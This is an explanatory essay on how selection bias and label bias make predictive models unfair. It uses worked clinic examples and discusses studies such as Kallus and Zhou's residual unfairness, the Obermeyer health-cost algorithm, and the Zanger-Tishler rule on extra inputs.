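| Reading | Ill, in the file | Well, in the file | Risk in the file | True risk | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 450 | 0.053 | 0.1 | no |
| Middle | 90 | 120 | 0.429 | 0.6 | no |
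| High | 90 | 20 | 0.818 | 0.9 | yes |
| All | 205 | 590 | 0.258 | 0.41 | |

A group-aware predictor learns these risks for group 1 and the correct ones for group 0. It flags middle readings in group 0 but not in group 1, where they indicate the same risk. Applied to all 1,000 people in group 1, it flags 180 of the 410 who are ill, a true positive rate of 0.439, compared with 0.878 in group 0. The false positive rate in group 1 falls from 0.237 to 0.034, but the total number of mistakes there rises from 190 to 250.

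None of this is visible in the file, because the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups and the records are identical to those of the label-shift clinic, where the disease really was rarer in group 1 and the group-aware predictor was right.

A group-blind predictor would do less harm here. As in the label-shift clinic, it flags every middle reading and so treats the two groups alike, though its scores are now too low for both. It has this advantage only if the inputs don't reveal the group.

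### What the inputs have to block

The selection ratio is 1 whenever S is independent of the outcome given the model's inputs (S ⊥ Y | inputs). In a causal graph, this requires the inputs to d-separate the selection node from the outcome. Pfohl and colleagues give this as the condition under which the best predictor for the selected people is also the best for the full population.

An arrow from the outcome to S violates the condition whatever inputs the model receives, because conditioning on other variables cannot close a direct arrow. An arrow from the group A to S is harmless if the model receives A. If it doesn't, the effect depends on the rest of the graph. Under covariate shift, the path is S ← A ↔ X → Y, and conditioning on X closes it. Under label shift, the path is S ← A ↔ Y, which stays open.

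*Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu, Sabri and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from policing. Police records cover people whom officers stopped, and stops depend on the neighbourhood and on a person's social and cultural traits. In the paper's causal graph, race affects those traits, neighbourhood affects income and work, and income and work affect drug use. Race and drug use are unrelated in the population but related in the records, because selection into the records (S) opens the path race → traits → S ← neighbourhood → income and work → drug use.

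A model that has income and work among its inputs is still correct, because conditioning on them closes the path. A correlation that selection creates between group and label therefore makes the predictor wrong only if the model lacks the variable that would close the path.

### Calibration and error rates in the full population

A predictor may be wrong about risks and still treat groups equally, so Pfohl and colleagues also worked out which fairness criteria survive selection. For the best group-aware predictor, the results are the same in every graph they studied:

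| What selection depends on | Scores correct in the full population | Equal calibration in the full population |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, group or both | yes | yes |
| Outcome only | no | yes |
| Outcome together with inputs, group or both | no | not guaranteed |

When selection depends only on the outcome, it changes everyone's odds by the same factor. People with the same score still have the same true risk, whatever their group, but that risk differs from the score. When selection also depends on the inputs, it can change people's odds by different factors, so two people with the same score can have different true risks. If one kind of person is more common in group 1, the same score then corresponds to a different average risk in that group, even though selection never depended directly on group membership.

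Pfohl and colleagues derive these results from an identity, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(Y | R, A) / P(Y | R) = [P(Y | R, A, S = 1) / P(Y | R, S = 1)] × [P(S = 1 | R, A) / P(S = 1 | R)] × [P(S = 1 | Y, R) / P(S = 1 | Y, R, A)]

Equal calibration in the full population means the left side equals 1. The first factor on the right equals 1 if the predictor is equally calibrated in the dataset. The other two equal 1 if people with the same score are equally likely to be selected in every group, both overall and among those with the same outcome. An auditor with only the dataset can check the first factor but has to make assumptions about the other two.

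A similar identity covers error rates, with the roles of score and outcome exchanged. Under label shift, a group-blind predictor has equal error rates across groups in the full population. This holds for every group-blind model, however badly trained, so it survives any kind of selection. Pfohl and colleagues list the guarantee as lost once selection depends on the group, which seems too pessimistic. Error rates can still differ between groups inside the dataset if selection depends on the inputs and the group together, so an audit might report a gap that the full population doesn't have.

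In the clinic whose file is missing half of group 1's ill patients, by contrast, the patients are missing at random, so the true positive rate of 0.439 is the same in the file as in the full population. An auditor would see the gap between the groups, but would probably attribute it to the disease being rarer in group 1.

Pfohl and colleagues also simulated training models on selected cases and testing them on the full population, in the setting where the groups differed both in their inputs and in the risk at given inputs. They used three selection mechanisms. In one, the chance of entering the dataset was 1 − 0.16x², where x is the single input, so it fell to zero at x = −2.5 and x = 2.5. The input averaged −2 in one group, and about 31% of that group had values outside this range, where there were no training data.

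In another, the chance of entering the dataset was 0.8 for people with the outcome and 0.4 for people without it, which turns a true risk of 0.5 into 0.667 for everyone. In the third, 80% of people without the outcome entered the dataset in both groups. Among people with the outcome, 50% entered in group 0 and 25% in group 1. The ratio of the entry rate with the outcome to the rate without it is therefore 0.625 in group 0 and 0.3125 in group 1, so a true risk of 0.5 becomes 0.385 and 0.238, respectively. The models' calibration curves agreed with the theory.

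### Outcomes that appear only after a decision

Often an earlier decision determines which cases enter the dataset. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a hospital learns whether patients have a disease only if a doctor orders the test, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used the bail example in *The Selective Labels Problem* to explain why it is hard to find out whether a model would outperform human decision-makers. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because those decision-makers chose them.

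*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this problem as the core difficulty in evaluating AI for such decisions, because the data come from the system that the AI is supposed to improve.

The error that selection causes in a predictor depends on what information the decision-maker used. Suppose a group of defendants have identical files and a true risk of reoffending of 0.6. The judge also sees them in court, can partly tell who will reoffend, and releases 30% of those who would and 60% of those who would not, a selection ratio of 0.5. The risk among released defendants is then 0.429, so a model trained on them would understate the risk of the people the judge detained. A judge who considered only the defendant's race would be far more unjust, but the risk within each racial group would still be correct in the data, because selection would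 depend on the group alone.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy computed on observed outcomes may instead be overstated where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

Missing labels also differ in kind. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates labels that exist but stay hidden, such as whether an untested patient has a disease, from labels that exist only after a favourable decision, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. In medicine, the decision may also change the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies forecasts of recovery after cardiac arrest, where some patients' treatment makes it impossible to know whether they could have recovered. Its evaluation relies on experts'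 guesses for those patients.

Demographic parity needs no labels, so an analyst can check it directly when only the labels are missing. If whole records are missing, the flag rates in the data can differ from those in the population. In the file missing half of group 1's ill patients, the group-aware rule flags 110 of 795 people in group 1, or 13.8%, compared with 20% in the full population.

### Graphs of missing data

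In *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) worked out what an analyst can recover from data that past decisions have censored. Their graphs give every variable a second node for its recorded version, which equals the variable if the past decision was favourable and is blank otherwise. The past decision serves as S. They assume that an unfavourable decision removes the entire record and that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, so receiving a loan doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

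If a computer program made the past decisions from recorded features alone, the risk given the inputs and the group, P(Y | X, A), is recoverable with enough data, but no amount of data makes the distribution of inputs, P(X), recoverable, because the inputs determined whose inputs are missing. If the group also affects the outcome directly, the ordinary estimate of the group-blind risk, P(Y | X), is wrong as well.

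Human decision-makers use information that the dataset does not record. Goel and colleagues borrow an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which a judge notices whether the defendant's family has come to court. If family support affects reoffending only through recorded features, P(Y | X, A) is still recoverable. If it affects reoffending directly, the path S ← family support → Y is open and P(Y | X, A) is not recoverable. Giving the judge an algorithm's recommendation does not change this problem.

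The effect of selection also depends on whether the features cause the outcome or the reverse. When a candidate's skill produces the test score, the outcome causes the features. Family support and the outcome Y then both affect the features X, so X is a collider. Conditioning on X opens the path S ← family support → X ← Y, which makes the ordinary risk estimate wrong, although the same selection is harmless when the features cause the outcome. In medical imaging, the disease usually causes the features in the image, so a doctor's unrecorded impressions are harder to dismiss as a source of bias there than in lending.

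Goel and colleagues also tested the consequences on two standard datasets, Adult (census income) and COMPAS (reoffending). They trained a simple classifier, deleted the training records with the lowest predicted chance of a favourable outcome, and left the test data complete. They then applied four published fairness algorithms. With one of these, the gap in false negative rates between groups was 0.006 on the censored COMPAS training data but 0.099 on the test data.

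That comparison mixes the effect of censoring with the usual drop in performance from training to test data. Results for an algorithm that reweights the training data separate the two more cleanly. On complete COMPAS test data, the gap between groups in favourable predictions was 0.234 with censored training data and 0.119 with complete training data. On Adult, the gaps were 0.241 and 0.071. The deletions depended only on the inputs, so they did not change the true risk at given inputs, but the fairness algorithms still failed.

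### Correct scores and unfair thresholds

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) explains how a predictor can remain unfair after it is corrected using a censored sample. A common correction, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, gives each group its own threshold so that the groups have the same true positive rate. To find the thresholds, the analyst needs to know how scores are distributed among people with the outcome, and a censored sample gives the wrong distribution even if each score in it is right.

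Suppose the baseline clinic's file lost half of group 1's low-reading patients, ill and well alike. The risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are still correct, and flagging middle and high readings still catches 87.8% of ill people in both groups in the full population. But the file now has only 385 of group 1's ill patients, and the rule catches 360 of them, so group 1's true positive rate appears to be 93.5%. An analyst who wants to equalise the rates might flag only a random 88% of group 1's middle readings, which lowers the rate in the file to about 87.8%. In the full population, group 1's rate would then be 82.5% while the other group's stayed at 87.8%, so the correction would make a fair rule unfair.

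Kallus and Zhou call the gap that remains after such a correction residual unfairness. They prove that under certain conditions it falls on the same group that the past decisions disadvantaged. Suppose a bank approved people with middling scores from one group but only those with excellent scores from another. Kallus and Zhou describe the first group as having received more "benefit of the doubt". Creditworthy people from the second group then have higher scores on average in the data than in the population, so an analyst who equalises true positive rates on these data sets their threshold too high.

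They illustrate this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half in each group, who differ in how many bank accounts and late payments they have. Past approvals depended only on these features, so the scores were correct for everyone. But every threshold for the disadvantaged group was higher when the correction used the censored data than when it used the full data. Any rule that equalised the true positive rate in the training data at a value between 0.58 and 0.95 left that group worse off in the population.

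Their real example is New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police officers stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model on the stops to predict whether a search would find a weapon, then adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated the rates that would follow if the police applied the model to the whole city:

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, among those stopped | Estimated for the whole city |
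|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Equalising both kinds of error gave a smaller spread, from 15% for non-Hispanic white people to 22% for white Hispanic people. These city-wide figures are estimates that rest on a strong assumption. Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to match the city's population by precinct and race, and assumed that within each precinct and racial group, all other features had the same distribution in the population as among the people stopped. Those features include 30 indicators of why the officer was suspicious, which have no obvious value for somebody no officer ever considered stopping. The simulation and the proofs are better evidence that residual unfairness exists than these estimates are of its size.

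### When selection makes a fair predictor unfair

Zhu, Sabri and colleagues start from the opposite end. They assume a population in which the best predictor is fair, then ask which kinds of selection would make a model trained on the selected data unfair there. Their answer is that two conditions must both hold:

- the outcome directly influences selection;
- the group also influences selection directly, or some other cause of selection is related to the group.

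A predictor is fair here if people from different groups who share the attributes the analyst has declared legitimate are equally likely to get a favourable prediction. If the only such attribute is the outcome itself, this means equal error rates. The second condition then concerns causes of selection that are related to the group among people with the same outcome. The proof assumes that every open path in the graph produces a statistical dependence.

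When the outcome influences selection, S is a collider between the outcome and the other causes of selection. Conditioning on S relates the outcome to variables that were useless for predicting it before, and if one of these is related to the group, the model begins to treat groups differently. The odds formula leads to the same conclusion. Its ratio is 1 if the outcome has no influence on selection and the inputs include every variable that does, and it is the same for everyone if the outcome is the only influence.

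The criterion was tested with a logistic regression on synthetic data. In the table, the F1 score combines precision and the true positive rate, and the last column gives the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions among people with the same outcome. Both are measured on the full population.

| Selection | F1 score | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.957 | 0.001 |
| Related to the group, not influenced by the outcome (first version) | 0.957 | 0.017 |
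| Related to the group, not influenced by the outcome (second version) | 0.957 | 0.015 |
| Influenced by the outcome only | 0.957 | 0.002 |
| Influenced by the outcome and by an attribute related to the group | 0.850 | 0.235 |

Selection on the outcome alone did not reduce the F1 score on the synthetic data, but it halved the true positive rate in the clinic. The F1 score probably held up because the synthetic inputs nearly determine the outcome, so few people have a risk close enough to the threshold for a change in the odds to matter. The fairness criterion concerns differences between groups, so a model can satisfy it while being badly wrong about everyone.

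This result is compatible with that of Kallus and Zhou, who found unfairness when selection depended only on the inputs and the group, because the two papers study different predictors. Zhu, Sabri and colleagues study the best predictor as it comes out of training, while Kallus and Zhou study a predictor after someone has adjusted its thresholds on the censored data. Both results hold in the example of the clinic that lost half of group 1's low readings, where the unadjusted rule was fair and the adjusted one was not.

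### The choice of reference population

Every statement about selection depends on who counts as "the full population". Suppose again that half of group 1's ill people never reach the clinic. If the clinic will use the model only for people who walk in, and the same people keep staying away, then group 1 patients with a middle reading do have a risk of 0.429, and the model is correct. If the health service uses the model to decide whom to invite from the whole district, the right figure is 0.6, and the model will overlook ill people the clinic has already missed.

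Fawkes and colleagues use the term "reference population" for the group of people for whom a fairness metric ought to hold. They argue that it should at least be the population on which the model will be used, and that there can be reasons to choose a broader one. For example, a firm might assess its hiring model on its own applicants or on everybody who applies for similar jobs. If the firm has a reputation for rejecting women, few women will apply, and those who do may be unusually strong candidates. Its decisions could then look fair among its applicants because of its past discrimination. Fawkes and colleagues think no choice is right in every case, and they ask analysts to say which population they have chosen, how it differs from their data and why they prefer it.

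The broadest population isn't always the best choice. Kallus and Zhou used the residents of New York's precincts, but the police stop people in the street, who may live somewhere else. In lending, a bank could reasonably choose all its applicants as the population, or also include people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Including them accounts for discouragement, but the bank has no records of them. Applicants can also remove themselves from the data. Kallus and Zhou note that some approved borrowers may take a better offer from another lender, and if creditworthy people get more of these offers, selection depends on the outcome even though the bank decided from recorded inputs alone.

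Fawkes and colleagues found selection bias in about 85% of the 14 benchmark datasets they examined. Researchers who use these datasets often have trouble identifying the reference population, because a benchmark is not tied to a particular clinic or bank that will use the model.

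## How errors in the labels change the predictor

Now suppose the clinic's file covers everyone in both groups, but some of its diagnoses are wrong. For some people, the recorded label Y differs from the true outcome Z. A predictor trained on the file learns to predict Y, but the clinic and its patients care about Z.

### The label-noise formula

Take people in one group with the same inputs, and call their true risk r. Two rates describe the errors in their labels. The rate of missed positives, b, is the share of people with the outcome who have a negative label. The rate of false positives, c, is the share of people without the outcome who have a positive label. Someone with a positive label either has the outcome and a correct label or lacks the outcome and has a wrong one. Adding the two probabilities gives

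recorded risk = (1 − b) r + c (1 − r) = c + (1 − b − c) r

The best predictor returns the recorded risk.

If b and c are the same for everyone in a group, the recorded risk is a straight-line function of the true risk. It rises with the true risk as long as b + c is below 1, so the scores still rank people within the group correctly. But the scores all lie between c and 1 − b. If b is 0.25 and c is 0, nobody in the group can score above 0.75, however clear the evidence of illness. Selection on the outcome instead multiplies the odds, which leaves a risk of 1 at 1. Very informative inputs therefore reduce the distortion from selection on the outcome but don't remove the distortion from wrong labels.

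Label errors also move the threshold. A clinic that flags scores above t is in effect flagging people whose true risk is above

(t − c) / (1 − b − c)

At a threshold of t = 0.5, the true risk needed for a flag is 0.5 only if the two label error rates, b and c, are equal. The scores are then wrong, but the decisions are right. When missed positives are the more common error, people need a true risk above 0.5 to be flagged.

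If both groups have the same b and c, a given score still means the same true risk in each. If the clinic had missed a quarter of the ill patients in both groups, the true positive rate would have fallen from 0.878 to 0.439 in both. The predictor treats the groups unequally when the label error rates differ between them, which is called an annotation disparity.

### A quarter of group 1's cases missed

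Now suppose that doctors diagnose everyone correctly in group 0 but miss a quarter of the ill patients in group 1, at every reading alike. The groups are otherwise identical. Group 1's file contains:

| Reading | People | True risk | Recorded risk | Ill | Recorded as ill | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 50 | 37.5 | no |
| Middle | 300 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 180 | 135 | no |
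| High | 200 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 180 | 135 | yes |
| All | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.3075 | 410 | 307.5 | 200 |

A group-aware predictor gives middle readings a score of 0.6 in group 0 and 0.45 in group 1, so the clinic flags them only in group 0. It catches 180 of the 410 ill patients in group 1, a true positive rate of 0.439, compared with 0.878 in group 0. To be flagged, a patient needs a true risk of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.667 in group 1. Because there are only three readings, the harm increases in steps as the labels miss more cases in group 1. Missing fewer than one case in six would have changed no decisions, and missing more than four in nine would have left nobody in that group flagged.

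An auditor who has only the recorded labels will find the scores perfectly calibrated in both groups. Precision will look similar too, at 0.675 (135/200) in group 1 and 0.72 in group 0. But the true precision in group 1 is 0.90 (180/200). The readings have the same distribution in both groups, so group 1's higher true precision comes from holding it to a stricter standard.

The gap in true positive rates remains visible. Doctors miss cases at the same rate at every reading, so the patients they do diagnose are a random three quarters of those who are ill. The clinic flags 135 of the 307.5 recorded cases, which is again 0.439. Fawkes and colleagues derive the same result for a predictor of reoffending. If every recorded reoffence is real and the errors don't depend on the inputs, an auditor can calculate the actual false negative rate exactly from the faulty labels, but can find only a range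 for the false positive rate and the precision. As with the missing patients, an auditor may still misread the gap at the clinic, because the disease looks rarer in group 1 (31% against 41%).

Here too, a group-blind predictor does less harm, provided the inputs don't reveal the group. It averages the two groups' recorded risks, so everyone with a middle reading scores 0.525 and is flagged. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.878, as they should. But the predictor looks unfair on the recorded labels. People who score 0.525 have a recorded risk of 0.6 in group 0 and 0.45 in group 1, and precision appears to be 0.72 in group 0 and 0.54 in group 1. Adding group membership as an input to correct this would produce the predictor that misses 230 of group 1's 410 ill patients.

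*Medicine After Death* (Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen, 2025) presents a case study in which fairness methods and tools for explaining models lead to wrong interpretations and corrections when the labels are systematically biased.

### Errors that depend on the inputs

Doctors are more likely to miss a disease when the signs are faint. Suppose that in group 1 they diagnose 144 of the 180 ill patients with high readings, but only 16 of the 180 with middle readings and 4 of the 50 with low readings. The recorded risks are then 0.72, 0.053 and 0.008. The clinic again flags only high readings in group 1, so its decisions are the same as before, but the audit comes out differently:

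| Measure | Group 0 | Group 1, a quarter missed at every reading | Group 1, faint cases mostly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, recorded labels | 0.878 | 0.439 | 0.878 |
| True positive rate, true outcomes | 0.878 | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| Precision, recorded labels | 0.72 | 0.675 | 0.72 |
| Precision, true outcomes | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate, recorded labels | 0.237 | 0.094 | 0.067 |
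| False positive rate, true outcomes | 0.237 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

In the last column, calibration, precision and the true positive rate look equal across groups because the predictor misses the same patients the doctors missed, and an undiagnosed patient doesn't count as a missed case in the audit. The clinic still flags fewer people in group 1 and has a lower false positive rate there, but an auditor would expect both if the disease were rarer in that group.

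I chose these numbers to make the gap vanish exactly, and real errors will usually hide only part of it.

Errors that depend on the inputs can also change how the predictor ranks patients by risk. If doctors missed nine tenths of the cases among patients with middle readings and none among those with low readings, true risks of 0.6 and 0.1 would be recorded as 0.06 and 0.1, which reverses their order.

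One common source of such errors is treating untested patients as healthy. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) call this disparate censorship when the resulting bias varies between groups, and they warn that models trained naively on such labels could amplify the bias. Suppose a diagnosis requires an accurate laboratory test, and the clinic tests a random three quarters of group 1. If it deletes the untested patients, the remaining data give the correct risks, because selection doesn't depend on the outcome. If it records them as healthy, the risks become 0.075, 0.45 and 0.675, and the group's true positive rate is halved.

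If doctors order the test mainly for patients with high readings, the label errors depend on the inputs. Removing untested patients from the data still leaves the estimated risks correct, as long as doctors choose whom to test using only the reading and the group. Recording untested patients as healthy can produce the kind of hidden gap shown in the table.

### Labels written by a language model

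Researchers often label large collections of scans by running software over the radiologists' reports. If the language model in the example from Jones and colleagues misses a quarter of the positive findings in Spanish reports and none in English ones, the patients with Spanish reports correspond to group 1.

A labeller can be accurate overall and still make many errors on one group. In the clinic where doctors miss a quarter of group 1's cases, about 95% of the 2,000 labels are correct. Better language models reduce b, but some bias remains as long as b differs between languages. The errors probably also depend on the inputs, since a faint shadow tends to lead to a hedged sentence in the report, which is easier to misread. An audit that uses the generated labels could then miss the problem.

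Someone fluent in each language can check the labels by rereading a random sample of reports. The sample must include reports labelled negative, because all the missed positives are among them. In group 1's file, about 15% of the negative labels are wrong, so a sample of 200 of them would contain about 30 errors. This check won't show whether the report itself was right about the patient. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation is hard to interpret without a reliable ground truth, and that the data may need to be relabelled under one consistent policy.

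They also give an example in which labelling by group is reasonable. Osteoporosis is more common in older people, and doctors consider age when they distinguish it from similar diseases. Two patients of different ages with the same scan may therefore get different diagnoses. A model that learns to do the same may be useful, as long as the hospitals that adopt it use the same criteria.

### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

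A label can be recorded correctly and still measure the wrong thing. A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of the outcome of interest, such as arrests in place of crimes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-documented case.

American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. The tools are normally proprietary, so outsiders can observe disparities but struggle to explain them, but these researchers had data on an algorithm used nationwide. Patients above the 97th percentile of its score qualified for the programme directly, and those above the 55th could join after discussing it with a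 doctor.

The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and did so well for both Black and white patients. At the same score, however, Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients have less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that remedying the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

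In the formula, the true outcome is great need and the recorded label is high cost. The rate of missed positives is the share of very sick people whose costs stay low, and it is higher among Black patients. Commenting on the study, Kusner and Loftus (2020) write in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that "treatment that is inaccessible is, by definition, cheaper".

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have missed this problem, accepting cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and clearing the model. I think that is right if the check covers only how well cost is measured and predicted. A check against a second measure of need would have exposed the problem, which is essentially how Obermeyer and colleagues found it.

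Need is itself a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the study, the approach assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Choosing patients is purely a matter of prediction only if that assumption holds. If some very sick patients gain little from extra help, choosing patients by even a perfect measure of need would misdirect some of that help.

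### Measurement and prediction as separate steps

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, offer a general framework for proxy labels that divides model building into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer decides how to approximate the true outcome from the recorded data. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict that approximation from the inputs. Developers can use held-out data to evaluate the prediction step but not the measurement step, because neither the training data nor the test data contains the true outcome. Developers who train on a convenient column have still taken the measurement step, by assuming that the column equals the outcome.

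Guerdan and colleagues recommend examining that assumption with the Oracle Test, which Alexandra Chouldechova and co-authors proposed in 2018 for a child-welfare tool. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns remain. With a perfect forecast of health costs, the programme would still pass over sick people who get little care.

They also recommend training on one proxy and testing on several others that experts consider reasonable. This is informative only if the other proxies don't share the first one's fault. Re-arrest and reconviction, for example, both depend on where the police look for crime.

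### Which proxies can reveal the bias

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives conditions under which a second proxy is good enough. If the true outcome Z causes the proxy Y, the proxy is unbiased when it doesn't depend on the group A among people with the same outcome (Y ⊥ A | Z). If the proxy causes the outcome, as high blood pressure causes strokes, the proxy is unbiased when the outcome doesn't depend on the group among people with the same proxy value (Z ⊥ A | Y). Blood pressure would then be a biased proxy if one group had more strokes than another at the same pressure.

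The main concern is equal calibration. A group-aware model that perfectly fits a biased proxy for the outcome is equally calibrated on the proxy but, barring coincidences, unequally calibrated on the true outcome. An unbiased proxy caused by the true outcome can reveal this problem, because a model that is unequally calibrated on such a proxy must also be unequally calibrated on the true outcome.

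The reverse inference, from a pass on the unbiased proxy to a pass on the truth, needs extra assumptions, because noise can mask a gap. For yes-or-no labels, the label-noise formula shows how much it masks. In the graphs that Mhasawade and colleagues study, the errors in such a proxy depend only on the true outcome, so b and c are the same for everyone. Among people with the same score, therefore,

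gap between groups on the proxy = (1 − b − c) × gap on the truth

The gap disappears only if b + c = 1, when the proxy carries no information about the outcome. But with b = 0.4 and c = 0.3, a true gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03, which an auditor could easily miss in a small sample.

Mhasawade and colleagues checked the theory on 10,000 artificial cases for each graph. They trained one model to predict each available label from the inputs and the group. The model trained on a biased proxy was equally calibrated across groups on that proxy, but not on the true outcome or on two unbiased proxies. The difference between groups looked larger on the less noisy unbiased proxy, as the formula predicts.

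They then reanalysed the health-cost case using synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which cover 48,784 patient-years and imitate the original data. They trained a linear model to predict spending and used chronic conditions as the unbiased proxy for health. Without race as an input, white patients had higher spending than Black patients at the same score, and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race closed the spending gap at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions. Similarly, in the clinic, adding the group to the inputs fixed calibration on the recorded labels but made the decisions unfair.

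This reanalysis depends on chronic conditions being an unbiased measure of health. A patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so poor access to care may leave chronic conditions undiagnosed as well as reduce costs. In that case the real difference in health is larger than the measured one. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy, and that it isn't clear how to identify a biased proxy without one.

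*On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) studies how to learn a classifier that is equally calibrated on the true labels across groups when only biased labels are available. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applies a tool called AEquity to the health-cost data. It compares total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, and reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients is enough to pick the least biased of the three, though the tool can choose only among labels that have been recorded.

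### When an accurate input makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, on the reasoning that useful information helps and the model will ignore the rest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this reasoning fails when the label is a proxy. Let f be the best prediction of the label from the inputs X, and g the best prediction from X and one more input. Measured against the true outcome Z,

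squared error of g − squared error of f = E[Var(g | X)] − 2 E[Cov(g, Z | X)]

where E is the average over people, Var the variance and Cov the covariance. The first term on the right measures how far the extra input moves the scores of people who are otherwise alike. The second shows whether it moves them towards the truth. If the covariance is zero or negative on average, the extra input makes predictions of the true outcome worse.

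From this they derive a rule that holds when the prediction is linear in the extra input. The rule is to leave the input out if, given the other inputs, its correlation with the true outcome is zero or has the opposite sign from its correlation with the label.

In the clinic example, group membership does not help predict who is ill once the reading is known, but it does help predict the faulty label. Even the group-blind predictor's scores are too low, and their average squared distance from the true risks is 0.0043. Adding group membership as an input doubles this to 0.0086, although the clinic records group membership without error.

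Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain the rule with policing. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is less likely to offend in future but more likely to be arrested. In graph terms, past arrests are a collider between policing and past behaviour, and a model that uses the arrest record conditions on that collider.

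In a simulation with standardised variables, arrests depend on policing and behaviour, with a weight of 0.4 on each. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the equations in the 2023 preprint imply that, among people with the same arrest record, policing has a covariance of +0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future behaviour. The model with neighbourhood as an input predicts arrests better and behaviour worse than the model without it.

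The rule does not catch every harmful input, because an input can do harm even when both signs agree. In the linear case, the error formula implies that an input with a positive link to the label does harm whenever its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the label. In the simulation, the signs agree once the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour exceeds about 0.09, but leaving neighbourhood out is still better until the effect reaches about 0.38.

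The researchers also tested the idea on two datasets. The first covered 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted re-arrest from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who reoffended, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted simulated offending better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The larger model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The experiment therefore can't establish which model is better in that county, because the answer depends on which assumption is true.

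The second dataset was the synthetic health-cost data, which does include a measure of need. Both models predicted future costs, one from 150 inputs and the other from the 128 left after removing past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. This evidence is stronger, although the doubts about using chronic conditions to measure need still apply.

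More inputs help if the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise. In other cases, applying the rule requires knowing the sign of a correlation with an outcome that the developer can't observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small subset of people, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to choose its inputs. If that isn't possible, a developer can simulate the outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and see whether the choice of inputs changes.

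### Outcomes that the institution's own acts change

Sometimes a label correctly records an outcome that the institution helped to cause. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that uses one model to decide whom to lend to and an older one to set interest rates. If the older model sets higher rates for one group, that group will default more often, and the lending model will learn to predict higher risk for its members. The bank's policy can thus create a difference between groups that then appears to justify treating them differently.

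The label-noise formula also covers this case if r is the risk without the bank's act, b the share of bad outcomes that the act prevents, and c the share of people who would otherwise have had a good outcome but have a bad one because of the act. Suppose a group's risk of default would be 0.1 at the ordinary interest rate, and a higher rate causes a tenth of those who would have repaid to default. The recorded risk is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.19. An auditor who checked every record would find no mistake, because those borrowers did default.

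An intervention that helps people can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose a nurse's visits prevent a quarter of the cases that would have developed in group 1, at every reading. The recorded risks are again 0.075, 0.45 and 0.675, but this time they are the true risks of people who get the visits. If the clinic uses them to decide who needs visits, it will stop visiting people with middle readings, whose risk without visits is 0.6.

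Fawkes and colleagues call these acts extra-classificatory policies, because they lie outside the decision that the model informs. They found such policies in 85% of their benchmark datasets and proxy labels in 69%. To measure how much a policy could distort a fairness test, they assume that it pushes everyone's outcome in the same direction, if at all. This assumption is plausible for an interest rate but less so for a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others.

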